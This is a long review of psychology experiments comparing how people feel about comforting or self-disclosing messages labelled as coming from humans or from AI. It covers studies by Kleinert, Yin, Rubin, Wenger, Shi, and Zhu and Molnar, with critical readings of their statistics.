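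Only six of the 359 people who started the first study were removed for voicing doubts, so the staging seems to have worked. Others may have kept doubts to themselves.

### What the AI disclosed

Kleinert and colleagues think participants felt closer to PaLM 2 because its characters disclosed more about themselves. They measured disclosure with software that calculates the share of words about the self, emotions and social life. PaLM 2's characters scored 38.0 and the real students 32.3. Participants tended to feel closer to partners with higher scores, and they disclosed slightly more when answering an AI. The researchers suggest that people hold back with strangers because the other person might react badly or misuse what they learn, while a program faces no such risk.

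Kleinert and colleagues published all the answers, translated from German, and some of them fit this account. Asked when she had last cried in front of someone, the Anna played by PaLM 2 described telling her mother about a breakup. The real student behind the other Anna wrote that she generally didn't cry in front of people and thought the last time was six or seven months earlier.

The real students could be much more revealing than PaLM 2 when asked about growing up. PaLM 2's Sarah wished she had spent more time in nature. The real student who appeared as Sarah wished that both her parents had gone to therapy before having children, and thought they should never have run a business together. PaLM 2 also started all six of its answers to this question with "If I could change anything about how I grew up". This repeats the question and reveals nothing, but a count of words about the self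 treats each "I" in it the same as an "I" in a confession.

The statistics also allow other explanations. The personal-question groups had only twelve partners, and the AI partners mostly had the higher disclosure scores. Any other distinctive feature of PaLM 2's answers, such as their tidiness or cheerful endings, would therefore also have correlated with greater closeness. Participants' own disclosure was not significantly related to how close they felt, although the article's discussion says it was.

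The conditions may also have favoured PaLM 2. The real students were told to answer within 90 seconds, and they wrote without reading anyone else's answers, so nobody had opened up to them first. No one had asked them to try to make a friend, either. Kleinert and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to build a relationship might still do better than an AI.

Experiments with openly labelled chatbots give the disclosure explanation little support. In *You Go First*, 86 people chatted with what they took for a chatbot, which either did or didn't disclose things about itself in return. The preliminary results showed no significant difference between the two versions. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the wider findings as mixed. In some studies, a chatbot that talked about itself got users to share deeper feelings, but in others it failed to create intimacy. In Freiburg, PaLM 2's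 extra disclosure gave it almost no advantage when it was labelled as an AI.

The label may matter here because it changes what the words mean. Participants who knew their partner was an AI still read that it was 25, lived in a shared flat and had cried over a sad book. A person who said these things would be confiding a little, but a program is making them up, and the more it "discloses", the more of its answers are fiction. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that talked about itself as a chatbot. With one, the label might have reduced closeness less, although the chatbot might also have had little to say about experiences such as crying.

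### What participants held back

To explain the label effect, Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label made people less motivated to take part in the exchange. Participants who believed their partner was an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 for those who believed it was human, and people who wrote more also felt closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.26). The share of words about themselves, their feelings and other people was the same in both groups, so those who believed they were writing to an AI weren't noticeably more guarded.

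The difference in how much people wrote can explain only a small part of the effect. The two groups differed by about 17 words, or a quarter of a standard deviation. If writing more made people feel closer, the correlation of 0.26 between words written and closeness means those 17 words would account for a difference in closeness of about 0.12, compared with the label effect of 0.45. The influence could also run the other way, because people probably write more to someone they already feel close to.

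The first ratings are a bigger problem for this explanation. Before answering any of the eight questions, the AI-label groups already rated closeness about 0.28 lower than the human-label groups with the same questions. Closeness then grew by 1.03 under the AI label and 1.21 under the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the label's effect was already present before the main exchange began.

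Participants who placed a high value on the welfare of other people and of nature felt closer than others did to partners labelled human, but not to partners labelled AI. Kleinert and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis and say it needs confirming.

### A "chatbot" that was really a person

Participants in the Freiburg experiment received the same answers whatever they wrote. Someone who described a parent's death got the same reply from Anna or Max as someone who wrote one bored line. The researchers deliberately chose questions that needed no follow-up, which kept the partners' words identical under both labels but removed much of what people get from talking to someone. A fixed answer could make a participant feel heard only by luck, and according to a theory described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, people feel close when the reply to something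 they disclose makes them feel heard.

In a 2018 experiment with live replies, labeling the conversation partner a person or a chatbot made no detectable difference. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings on something that worried them or their schedule for the day. They told some that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot, but a person answered everyone. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz design. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that chatbots weren't yet good enough to give specific replies to someone's feelings. The conversations lasted 25 minutes, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, and *Replika in the Metaverse* reports 98 participants.

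People who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner than people who had talked about their schedules. The benefit was about the same whether the partner was labelled a chatbot or a person, and participants disclosed just as much in both cases.

The simplest explanation for the difference between this result and Freiburg's is the number of participants. The Freiburg label effect was about 0.24 standard deviations. An experiment with 98 people, half under each label, would detect an effect of that size less than a quarter of the time, so Ho, Hancock and Miner could easily have missed such a penalty.

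The two experiments also measured different effects of the label. Ho and her colleagues compared how much people benefited from discussing feelings instead of facts, and a label can lower every rating by the same amount without changing that benefit. The closest equivalent in the Freiburg experiment is the increase in closeness during the exchange, and the label made no clear difference to that either. On this view, the results hardly conflict, because people may like a partner less from the start when they think it is a program and still gain about as much from the conversation.

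Live replies could be another reason. For 25 minutes, Ho's participants could see from the replies that their partner was following what they said, while people in Freiburg had little to judge by except the partner's stories and the label. In 2018, participants who expected a chatbot and got a person's attentive answers may also have been pleasantly surprised, which would have offset any dislike of chatbots. German students in 2024 already knew what to expect from a chatbot.

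### What other comparisons found

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined the results of 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared how people responded to a human partner and to an "agent" (a chatbot, robot or virtual character) that did its job equally well. People disclosed about as much to agents as to humans and were about as satisfied with the interaction. But they liked agents less (by 0.35 standard deviations) and felt less strongly that a real partner was present (by 0.28). They were also less generous to agents, for example when dividing money in a game (by 0.65).

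On rapport, empathy and similar qualities, people who only read a description and imagined the exchange rated agents 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans. In real-time interactions, the difference was close to zero. Freiburg's 0.24 falls between the two, which would make sense for an exchange that looked live but in which nobody responded. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues had only three studies of rapport itself. Also, in many of the real-time studies, including Ho's, a person secretly played the agent, so those studies tested what people think of a partner they believe to be a program, not what a program can do.

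More recent findings on disclosure conflict. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, participants reported disclosing equally intimate things to a chatbot and a human. But PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people opened up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction, although they rated the conversations about equally good overall. One of its researchers said that a human introduction can encourage people to open up even when they suspect a bot. Ho later reported in her Stanford dissertation (2018) that people's disclosure and future well-being did depend on the partner's identity. She also told readers of Public Health Post that a chatbot can be more distracting than a person in some conversations.

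The experiment doesn't establish how people respond to the chatbots they use now. Kleinert and colleagues note that PaLM 2 was out of date by the time they submitted their article, and suspect that newer models would create more closeness. Their participants were also not typical of people who might seek comfort from a stranger. All were heterosexual university students aged 18 to 35, and none had mental health problems or was in therapy. Bastian Schiller, one of the researchers, told the University of Freiburg that chatbots could offer relationship-like experiences to people with few social contacts. Such people might mind the AI label less because they have fewer alternatives, or more because it reminds them that they aren't talking to a person. To find out, researchers would have to recruit them and have the chat partner respond to what they write.

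## Words of comfort labelled as human or AI

In the Freiburg study, the partners' answers did not depend on what the participant wrote. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) used the same crossed design, but gave each participant a reply about their own problem.

### Replies to real problems

Yin and colleagues asked 540 people on Prolific to record a spoken description of a complex situation they were dealing with. One mother was wondering whether to send her son to live with his father, and another participant had just lost a job. The researchers dropped 39 people who had said too little. For each of the others, either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply meant to make the person feel understood. The researchers kept the chatbot's replies to the typical length of the human ones.

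When participants came back to read their reply, some saw a label saying another person had written it and others saw one saying Bing Chat had, whether or not this was true. The 456 who finished rated, from 1 to 7, how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The average of these six ratings is the score for feeling heard.

*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reruns the analysis on the researchers' data, gives an average of 5.74 for the AI's words and 5.17 for people's. By label, the averages are 5.81 for "human" and 5.13 for "AI". The AI label lowered the scores of human replies as much as those of AI replies (the interaction was practically zero, p = 0.94), so the averages of the four groups work out at about:

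| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: human** | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| **Source: AI** | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The two groups with true labels, top left and bottom right, scored almost the same. With about 115 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from the AI being almost half a point behind to a quarter of a point ahead. The top right group felt the least heard of all. They read something a person had written for them but believed a chatbot had written it, so faults in the AI's writing can't explain their low score.

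Participants also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, whether the responder understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder:

| Rating | AI's words compared with a person's | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

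The AI's wording improved all four ratings about equally, but the AI label lowered connection almost three times as much as accuracy. Participants can check a reply's accuracy against their own story, and who wrote it makes little difference to that. When the labels were true, the AI's replies therefore seemed slightly more accurate than people's but created slightly less connection, although neither difference is firmly established.

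Bing Chat mostly offered emotional support. The human writers made more practical suggestions and wrote more about their own experiences. Of ten Bing Chat replies that the Korean course prints in full, eight contain the phrase "sounds like a very", followed by a word such as "difficult" or "stressful", and seven include a statement about what the reader deserves, usually happiness or peace. Each participant read only one reply, so nobody could notice the repetition. Someone who took a new problem to the same chatbot every week would probably notice it, and the advantage of the chatbot's wording might shrink.

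### The same AI replies under two labels

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a reply labelled as coming from a human or an AI, but a language model wrote every reply. The studies therefore test the effect of the label, but can't show whether humans or AI write better replies.

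People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The label effect appeared across different reply lengths, response delays, numbers of exchanges and language models.

Rubin and colleagues divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, feeling it with them, and caring about them. The label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling or care. This fits Yin and colleagues' results, where the AI label lowered ratings of accuracy the least and ratings of connection the most. Readers who think a program wrote "I'm heartbroken for you" have reason to discount it, because it is a claim about the writer's own feelings. Whether a reply restates the problem correctly doesn't depend on who wrote it.

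Participants also consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, they were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. This shows that they valued the human reply for more than its wording. But waiting is easy in an experiment, where nobody is relying on the answer, and someone awake and upset at three in the morning might choose differently.

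Some participants suspected that a reply labelled "human" had been written with AI help, although nobody had suggested this to them. The more they believed it, the less empathic they found the reply. The suspicion may have made the reply seem less empathic, but participants may also have suspected AI because they found the reply cold or generic.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) varied what readers believed about the source of medical advice by labelling it as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. In their first study, with 1,050 people, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the human label. The label for joint work lowered them by 0.26, so readers gave almost no credit for the human's part. Reliability ratings fell by similar amounts, but the label made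 no difference to how easy readers found the advice to understand.

In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-researchers, warns that messages may stop seeming sincere if people come to assume that AI writes all of them. People who write their own condolences would then seem less sincere because others use AI. The medical study supports part of this argument, since merely mentioning AI help lowered the ratings. It doesn't show how readers respond when they have only a general suspicion of AI use.

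### Relationship advice

Two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) have a reputation for contradicting these results, mostly because of the first. The researchers showed people advice for a friend facing a break-up. Half of the 100 texts came from people and half from GPT-4, all selected because earlier readers had found them the most human. Each participant rated five texts, which were all labelled as human, all labelled as AI, or all unlabelled.

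Participants rated GPT-4's advice higher than human-written advice for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58 on a 5-point scale), for recognising the friend's feelings and for wanting to help. These differences held under every label, and the label had no significant effect on any rating. GPT-4 had no advantage on whether the writer seemed to have similar emotions or experiences.

However, 288 of the 931 participants (31%) couldn't correctly recall afterwards what they had read about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded them, but some of the remaining participants may have remembered the label when asked and still hardly thought about it while reading. The final groups contained 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with none. If the groups began at about the same size, far more people were excluded from some than from others, so the remaining participants may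 no longer be comparable.

Still, both human and AI texts received lower average scores on all four ratings when they were labelled as AI than when they were labelled as human. For overall quality, the difference had a p-value of 0.038, which many psychologists would call significant, but Festor and colleagues had set a stricter limit of 0.01.

They then repeated the experiment with 500 people and a much more noticeable label. Every page stated who had supposedly written the advice, next to a picture of a robot or the silhouette of a person. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60, and ratings of how much the writer seemed to share the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. Both differences were significant even by the stricter limit. The label had no significant effect on the other two ratings.

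Together, the two experiments suggest that a label affects readers only if they notice it. They give little reason to think that readers of relationship advice are immune to labels. They also show that good wording can outweigh the label. In the second, GPT-4's texts scored 0.59 higher for quality than the human ones, nearly twice the drop caused by the AI label.

If users overlook a company's small-print notice that they are talking to a chatbot, the notice satisfies a rule without changing how they read the messages. For the same reason, an experiment that finds no label effect needs to show that its participants had the label in mind.

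### Outsiders who knew the author

Like the participants in the advice experiments, those in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* judged texts meant for someone else. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 people compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. For each account, participants saw one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person, rated the compassion in both, and chose the one that addressed the experience better.

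The human replies were better than average. In the first two experiments, they came from the five writers out of ten whom a panel had ranked most compassionate. In the other two, they came from volunteers on a Canadian crisis line. The volunteers were trained to help people by telephone, though, so their written replies may not have reflected their full skill. In a separate comparison, readers rated those replies no higher than the selected amateurs' replies.

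In the second and third experiments, some participants saw who had written each reply and others didn't. The percentages show how often they chose the AI's:

| Human writers | Authors hidden | Authors shown |
|---|---|---|
| Selected amateurs | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 74% | 62% |

Telling people whether a human or an AI wrote each reply lowered the AI's share by 11 or 12 percentage points, but it stayed above 50% both times. The AI's lead in compassion ratings fell by more than half, from 0.65 to 0.27 points against the amateurs and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the volunteers. In the fourth experiment, everyone was told who wrote the replies, and the AI again scored higher for compassion (3.91 against 3.41 on a 5-point scale). Its lead was always larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

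The AI did better here than in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where AI and human responses tied when labelled truthfully. The newer model may be one reason. Another may be that the raters weren't the ones in trouble, so they could admire a well-made expression of sympathy without asking whether anybody meant it. Someone whose father has just died may also want the sympathy to be meant. But participants in the two experiments differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show why the results differed.

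### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

The researchers decided who would answer in all of these experiments except part of Rubin and colleagues' work. Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht let people choose, and never lied about who had written the response. Their article, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describes four studies with 691 participants in total.

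In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then drew a reply from one of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and rated it. They did this 16 or 20 times. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and said whether they wanted a person or an AI to reply to each. Hours later, they received real replies to one or two of them from the source they had chosen.

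People chose a human modestly more often than the AI (57.1%, 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4% of the time). In the first study, 61% of participants mostly chose humans, 25% mostly chose the AI and the rest split their choices evenly. With so many draws, some people probably tried the other deck out of curiosity, which would pull the average towards 50% and understate the preference.

Yet participants rated the AI's replies higher. On a 7-point scale of feeling heard, the gap was 0.84 in the second study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It fell to 0.21 in the third, which reused the replies by selected amateurs and crisis-line volunteers, and was 0.26 in the fourth, which used real situations and replies from strangers on Prolific. Wenger and colleagues call this combination of choices and ratings a paradox. It is less paradoxical if people want something from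 a human reply that the ratings don't capture. The AI's replies did not consistently score higher on how authentic they seemed or how connected people felt to the writer, at least when the human replies were good.

Oddly, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, by an average of 0.23 to 0.78 points across the four studies. Perhaps they took the question to mean how much work such a reply would have taken a person. In the second and third studies, feeling heard rose more steeply with perceived effort when a person had written the reply. Human writers can apparently make people feel much more heard by trying hard, but many of the writers in these studies didn't seem to have done so.

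Participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen, so nobody who wanted a human got an AI, or vice versa. In the fourth study, they may have chosen the AI for the problems it was best suited to, which could partly explain its higher scores.

### Choosing an AI and getting a person

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated which partner people preferred from which partner they got. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. In two of the three experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Everyone knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The AI was GPT-4o in the first of these two experiments and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

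In the three experiments, 75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2% of participants chose the AI. In the 944 conversations analysed from the last two, ratings depended heavily on the original choice. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who got a person, and their satisfaction was 1.22 points higher. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did not score significantly higher on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue, but those who got it were about half a point more satisfied than those who got a person.

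People who wanted a human and got a program were not clearly worse off. Getting the human they wanted didn't raise participants' ratings either, and on average those who did felt they received less emotional support from the person than they had expected.

The researchers checked whether the AI had been more empathic towards people who had chosen it. They had another language model score the empathy in its messages and found no difference between the two groups. An automatic score may miss subtler differences, but the participants seem to have read similar messages differently. This resembles a label effect, since in both cases what people bring to the words changes how they feel about them.

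The article's title slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers couldn't assign people's preferences. People who chose the AI already believed it was much less judgemental than a person, and they might have enjoyed it just as much if nobody had asked them to choose. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage is concentrated among people who prefer it, but not that choosing improves the conversation.

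The AI also wrote much longer messages, averaging 57 words compared with 15 for the human listeners, who had to type theirs within a time limit. Participants wrote 29 words per message to the AI and 21 to a person. In Freiburg, people who believed they were writing to an AI wrote less, but there the partner's answers didn't depend on what they wrote.

After the chat, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would choose an AI or a person next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of the change in these experiments was away from AI, among people assigned to a person. About 62% of them had chosen AI beforehand, and that share fell by 17 points. They had found the stranger less judgemental than they feared. Among people assigned to the AI, about 68% had chosen it beforehand, so their preference hardly changed,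 although the researchers emphasise how contact with AI draws people towards it.

A longer study gives better evidence of a move towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those with personal topics to discuss, the share who would take personal issues to an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would take them to a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could name both). Those who had discussed impersonal topics hardly changed, so daily chatbot use alone doesn't explain the shift.

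### Why the choices differ

In Wenger and colleagues' studies, people chose a human about six times in ten, while roughly two thirds of participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments chose the AI. Growing familiarity with AI can't explain the difference, because the two teams collected their data at overlapping times and the AI's share fell with each successive experiment Shi and colleagues ran between March 2025 and April 2026. Imagined situations don't explain it either, because people in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study still preferred humans for their own problems.

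Shi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the format. Wenger and colleagues offered a single written reply, whereas Shi's participants expected a live conversation. People may fear being judged when they confide in a stranger for five minutes and watch them react, a risk that is small when they only receive a kind note. The participants' beliefs support this account. Those who chose the AI rated it 1.93 points better than a human for not judging them, on a 7-point scale, but thought a human would be very slightly more supportive. Those who chose a human thought the two would be equally non-judgemental and expected 2.24 points more support from a human.

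What people were offered instead of an AI also mattered, perhaps more. Shi and colleagues offered "another participant", so it was clear that the human was a stranger taking the same survey. Wenger and colleagues offered "a human". Their human writers were strangers too, but people could picture somebody warmer. At the start of the 28-day study, where "human" could mean a friend or a therapist, 82.1% of participants named a human as someone they would talk to about personal issues and 25.4% named an AI.

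Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require offering the same people a note or a live chat, and a stranger or a friend. But the two are compatible, and both suggest that there is no general answer to whether people prefer comfort from humans or AI. Many people will prefer a program to being watched by a stranger, but may prefer a friend to either.

### How much the label matters, and to whom

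Yin and colleagues measured the largest effect on recipients, a loss of 0.49 standard deviations in feeling heard. The losses were about a quarter of a standard deviation for medical advice, in the second experiment on relationship advice and in the Freiburg exchange. Suppose one person reads a reply labelled human and another reads the same reply labelled AI. If the label made no difference, the first would feel better about it half the time. With the smaller effect this rises to about 57%, and with the larger one to about 64%. The label makes a noticeable difference on average but is a poor guide to how any one person will react.

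The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size. It appeared throughout Rubin and colleagues' nine studies, and it returned in the relationship-advice research once people noticed the label. The exceptions, such as the 2018 experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner, were mostly too small to detect a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. A few researchers account for much of this work, which is a reason for caution. Goldenberg took part in both Rubin's and Shi's studies, and Inzlicht in both Ovsyannikova's and Wenger's. Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry also co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review that describes the same opposing effects of wording and label. But other teams, including some in Germany and the Netherlands, have also found the label effect.

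The label effect usually isn't large enough to cancel the advantage of the AI's wording. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that this advantage is 0.55 standard deviations in short replies, roughly equal to the largest label effect and twice the smaller ones. They also report that paying people to write better replies didn't close the gap. However, the human writers in all these comparisons were strangers. A friend who remembers the last three times the landlord caused trouble can say things that a stranger or a chatbot without that history can't.

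Some participants evidently minded the AI label much more than others, and some may not have minded it at all. In Yin and colleagues' data, ratings of connection varied more under the AI label (a standard deviation of 1.86) than under the human label (1.42). If the AI label had lowered everyone's rating by the same amount, the spread would have been the same under both labels.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest who these people are, although the labels in their study were always true, so the results can't show the effect of the label alone. People who expect a human to be more supportive stand to lose the most when they learn that a program is answering, while those who mainly fear being judged may be relieved. A user who wants a problem summed up correctly will lose little if the summary is labelled as AI, but one who wants somebody to feel sorry for them will probably lose more.

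## Messages that could have come from either

In most experiments on comforting words, recipients saw a label showing who had written the reply. Emails and texts have no such label, and the sender of a warm message may have written it or asked a chatbot to. Zhu and Molnar tested what people think of the sender when nobody mentions AI and when somebody points out that AI might have written the message.

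### The sender's rating in four conditions

In November 2024, for the first of two experiments, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend with a broken leg, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's comments on a project. ChatGPT had generated all four emails. One group then read that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and a third that Alex could have done either. The fourth group read nothing about authorship, and the instructions didn't mention AI.

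Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. The researchers combined these into a score on which 0 is the average for the whole sample:

| What participants read about the email | Rating of the sender |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who read nothing about authorship rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word. Reminding people that the text could have come from a person or an AI lowered the rating by 0.26 compared with the human label, and the AI label lowered it by 1.33. When participants described Alex in their own words, only the AI-label group was noticeably less positive.

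The AI label's effect was about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with a quarter to a half of one for comforting replies. It was probably larger because Alex was a person who had handed the job to a chatbot, while an AI that comforts a stranger answers on its own behalf. In the thank-you scenario, the participant had driven Alex to hospital and cooked Alex's meals for a month, and one participant would have been "very upset and hurt" to get an AI's thanks in return. So the 1.7 figure can't be applied to someone wondering whether a stranger in a chat window is a bot.

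Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 people and new texts, including an apology for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile. The results were the same, according to Dolan's *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (2026). People who were told nothing about who wrote the texts also assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

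### A weighted average

Zhu and Molnar's model averages V(human) and V(AI), the ratings given when recipients know who wrote the message, weighted by p, the recipient's estimate of the chance that a human wrote it. In the first experiment, V(human) is 0.39 and V(AI) is −0.94. The "either" group's rating of 0.13 lies between them, as the model predicts, and solving for p gives about 80%. On average, participants rated Alex as if there were a one-in-five chance that a chatbot had written the email. Given the margins of error, that chance could be from about one in ten to three in ten.

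For the group that read nothing, the model's estimate of p, the implied chance that a person wrote the message, is slightly above 100%. A probability can't exceed 100%, but the excess is well within the margin of error. The data are consistent with an implied chance of AI of at most about 6%, which is good evidence that people assume by default that a person wrote the message.

If the "either" group's rating had matched the rating under the human label, the reminder would have made no difference, perhaps because people stuck to their default or refused to suspect Alex without proof. If the rating had fallen below −0.94, no value of p could have explained it. Doubt itself would then have lowered the rating, for instance because people resent being kept guessing.

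The actual result rules out a cost that large, but not a smaller one. Zhu and Molnar didn't ask participants how likely they thought it was that AI had written this particular email, and without that figure, any rating between the two labels fits the model for some value of p. The same 0.13 could mean quite different things:

| If participants thought a human author was | The model predicts | Actual rating minus prediction |
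|---|---|---|
| 95% likely | 0.32 | −0.19 |
| 80% likely | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 50% likely | −0.28 | +0.41 |

In the first row, doubt lowers Alex's score by an extra 0.19. In the last, participants give Alex the benefit of the doubt, which raises the score by 0.41. Zhu and Molnar think participants may have done something like this because wrongly accusing a friend can do more damage than being naive. They also suggest people may prefer to believe their friends write their own messages. Participants thought 25% of the people close to them used AI for messages at least weekly, compared with 32% of Americans in general.

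The average could also hide differences between people. Perhaps everyone marked Alex down a little, or four in five ignored the reminder and one in five treated the email as written by AI. All participants also read the email before learning anything about its origin, so the "either" group had already formed an impression of Alex. Someone who doubts an email's origin from the first line may read it less generously.

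### Whether people were too trusting

Zhu and Molnar call the impressions in the "nothing" and "either" groups overly positive, because 46% of participants admitted to using AI for a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But 46% is the share of people who used AI, not the share of messages they used it for. The average participant had used it on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of days, and probably wrote other messages unaided on those days. The 46% also includes people who only had AI edit their text. For an ordinary email, a one-in-five chance that a chatbot wrote the whole thing may even be too high.

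Readers were not suspicious enough of these emails. ChatGPT wrote all of them, and some sounded like it. The thank-you note to the friend includes the line "you stepped in like a ray of sunshine". A reader who knows how chatbots write should have been more suspicious of that note than of an average email.

Using AI often may make people more tolerant of it without making them quicker to suspect it. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar reports that when participants were told nothing about who wrote a message, those who used AI at least every other day formed essentially the same impressions as those who never used it. When told that AI had written the message, the frequent users judged the sender slightly less harshly than the non-users did.

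### Mixed sets of profiles

Researchers were studying such suspicions before ChatGPT existed. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, had people rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles, all of which the hosts had written. In the first of three experiments, with 389 people, one group believed that the hosts had written the profiles and the other believed that an AI system had generated them all. The average rating was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups.

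In the other two experiments, participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. Now they trusted hosts less if the profile was labeled as AI-written or if they suspected that it was. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

The simple model can't explain this with the values from the first experiment. If a human profile and an AI profile are both worth 66.6, a profile that could be either should also be worth 66.6, whatever p is. It seems more likely that V(AI) depends on how other hosts' profiles are written. When only some hosts use AI, readers may take it as a sign that those hosts are lazy or have something to hide, which they can't infer when the website writes everyone's profile. Doubt itself could also lower trust, but that wouldn't explain why profiles clearly labelled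 as AI in the mixed set lost trust too.

This could also help explain why the AI label did so much damage to Alex, who had apparently chosen to use a chatbot when other people write their own thank-you notes. If almost everyone used AI for such messages, the penalty might shrink, and it would matter less whether a message came from a chatbot. But people might then expect less of written thanks in general.

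*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared human-written posts with versions that AI had altered, using readers who had no reason to be suspicious. The researchers expected readers to trust the altered posts more because they were more clearly written. They concluded instead that readers trust an altered post about as much as a human-written one if the alteration arouses no suspicion, much as Zhu and Molnar found with emails.

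### Suspicion in a live chat

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied suspicion between people who were talking to each other. They had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a chat app for about seven minutes. The app randomly offered some participants "smart replies", short suggested answers that users can send with one click, as in Gmail. These made up 14% of all messages, and the app did not mark them for the recipient.

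After the chat, participants estimated how often their partner had used smart replies and rated the partner. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and friendly they found the partner, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. Suspected use correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion.

Actually using smart replies had the opposite effect, which Hohenstein and colleagues could estimate because the app randomly assigned who was offered them. Participants felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and rated those partners as more cooperative, probably because the suggestions were mostly cheerful. This resembles the experiments on comforting words, where the AI's wording helped even though the AI label hurt. Here, someone could benefit from using AI and still be rated lower if their partner suspected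 it.

Hohenstein's experiment didn't assign suspicion at random, however. A participant who found a partner curt or annoying may have decided afterwards that the partner must have been using smart replies. This is plausible because in Yan and colleagues' group chats, people's verdicts on who was an AI were somewhat related to how human and trustworthy they had found each teammate, but hardly at all to who really was one. So Hohenstein's results don't show how much of the partner's lower ratings was due to suspicion. An experimenter could find out by telling randomly chosen participants that their partner might be using smart replies.

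### Counsellors mistaken for AI

Some people in distress also question whether they are talking to a person. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline between May 2024 and March 2025. Trained human counsellors answered all of them without AI assistance. A language model searched the conversations and found 1,157 (1.5%) in which the client suspected they were talking to an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

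Loebner Prize interrogators had also mistaken people for machines, but they were there to look for machines, while these clients wanted help. In 250 of the conversations, the client made clear that they didn't want an AI. One wrote, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". The client preferred an AI in only two conversations.

The suspicions often arose after the counsellor didn't answer a question directly, or gave repetitive, impersonal or slow replies. Shah and colleagues point out that a busy counsellor handling several chats, or following a safety script, might write the same way. In Yan's teams, by contrast, people tended to suspect teammates who replied fast. Perhaps people suspect a machine whenever a partner doesn't behave as they expect a caring or ordinary person to.

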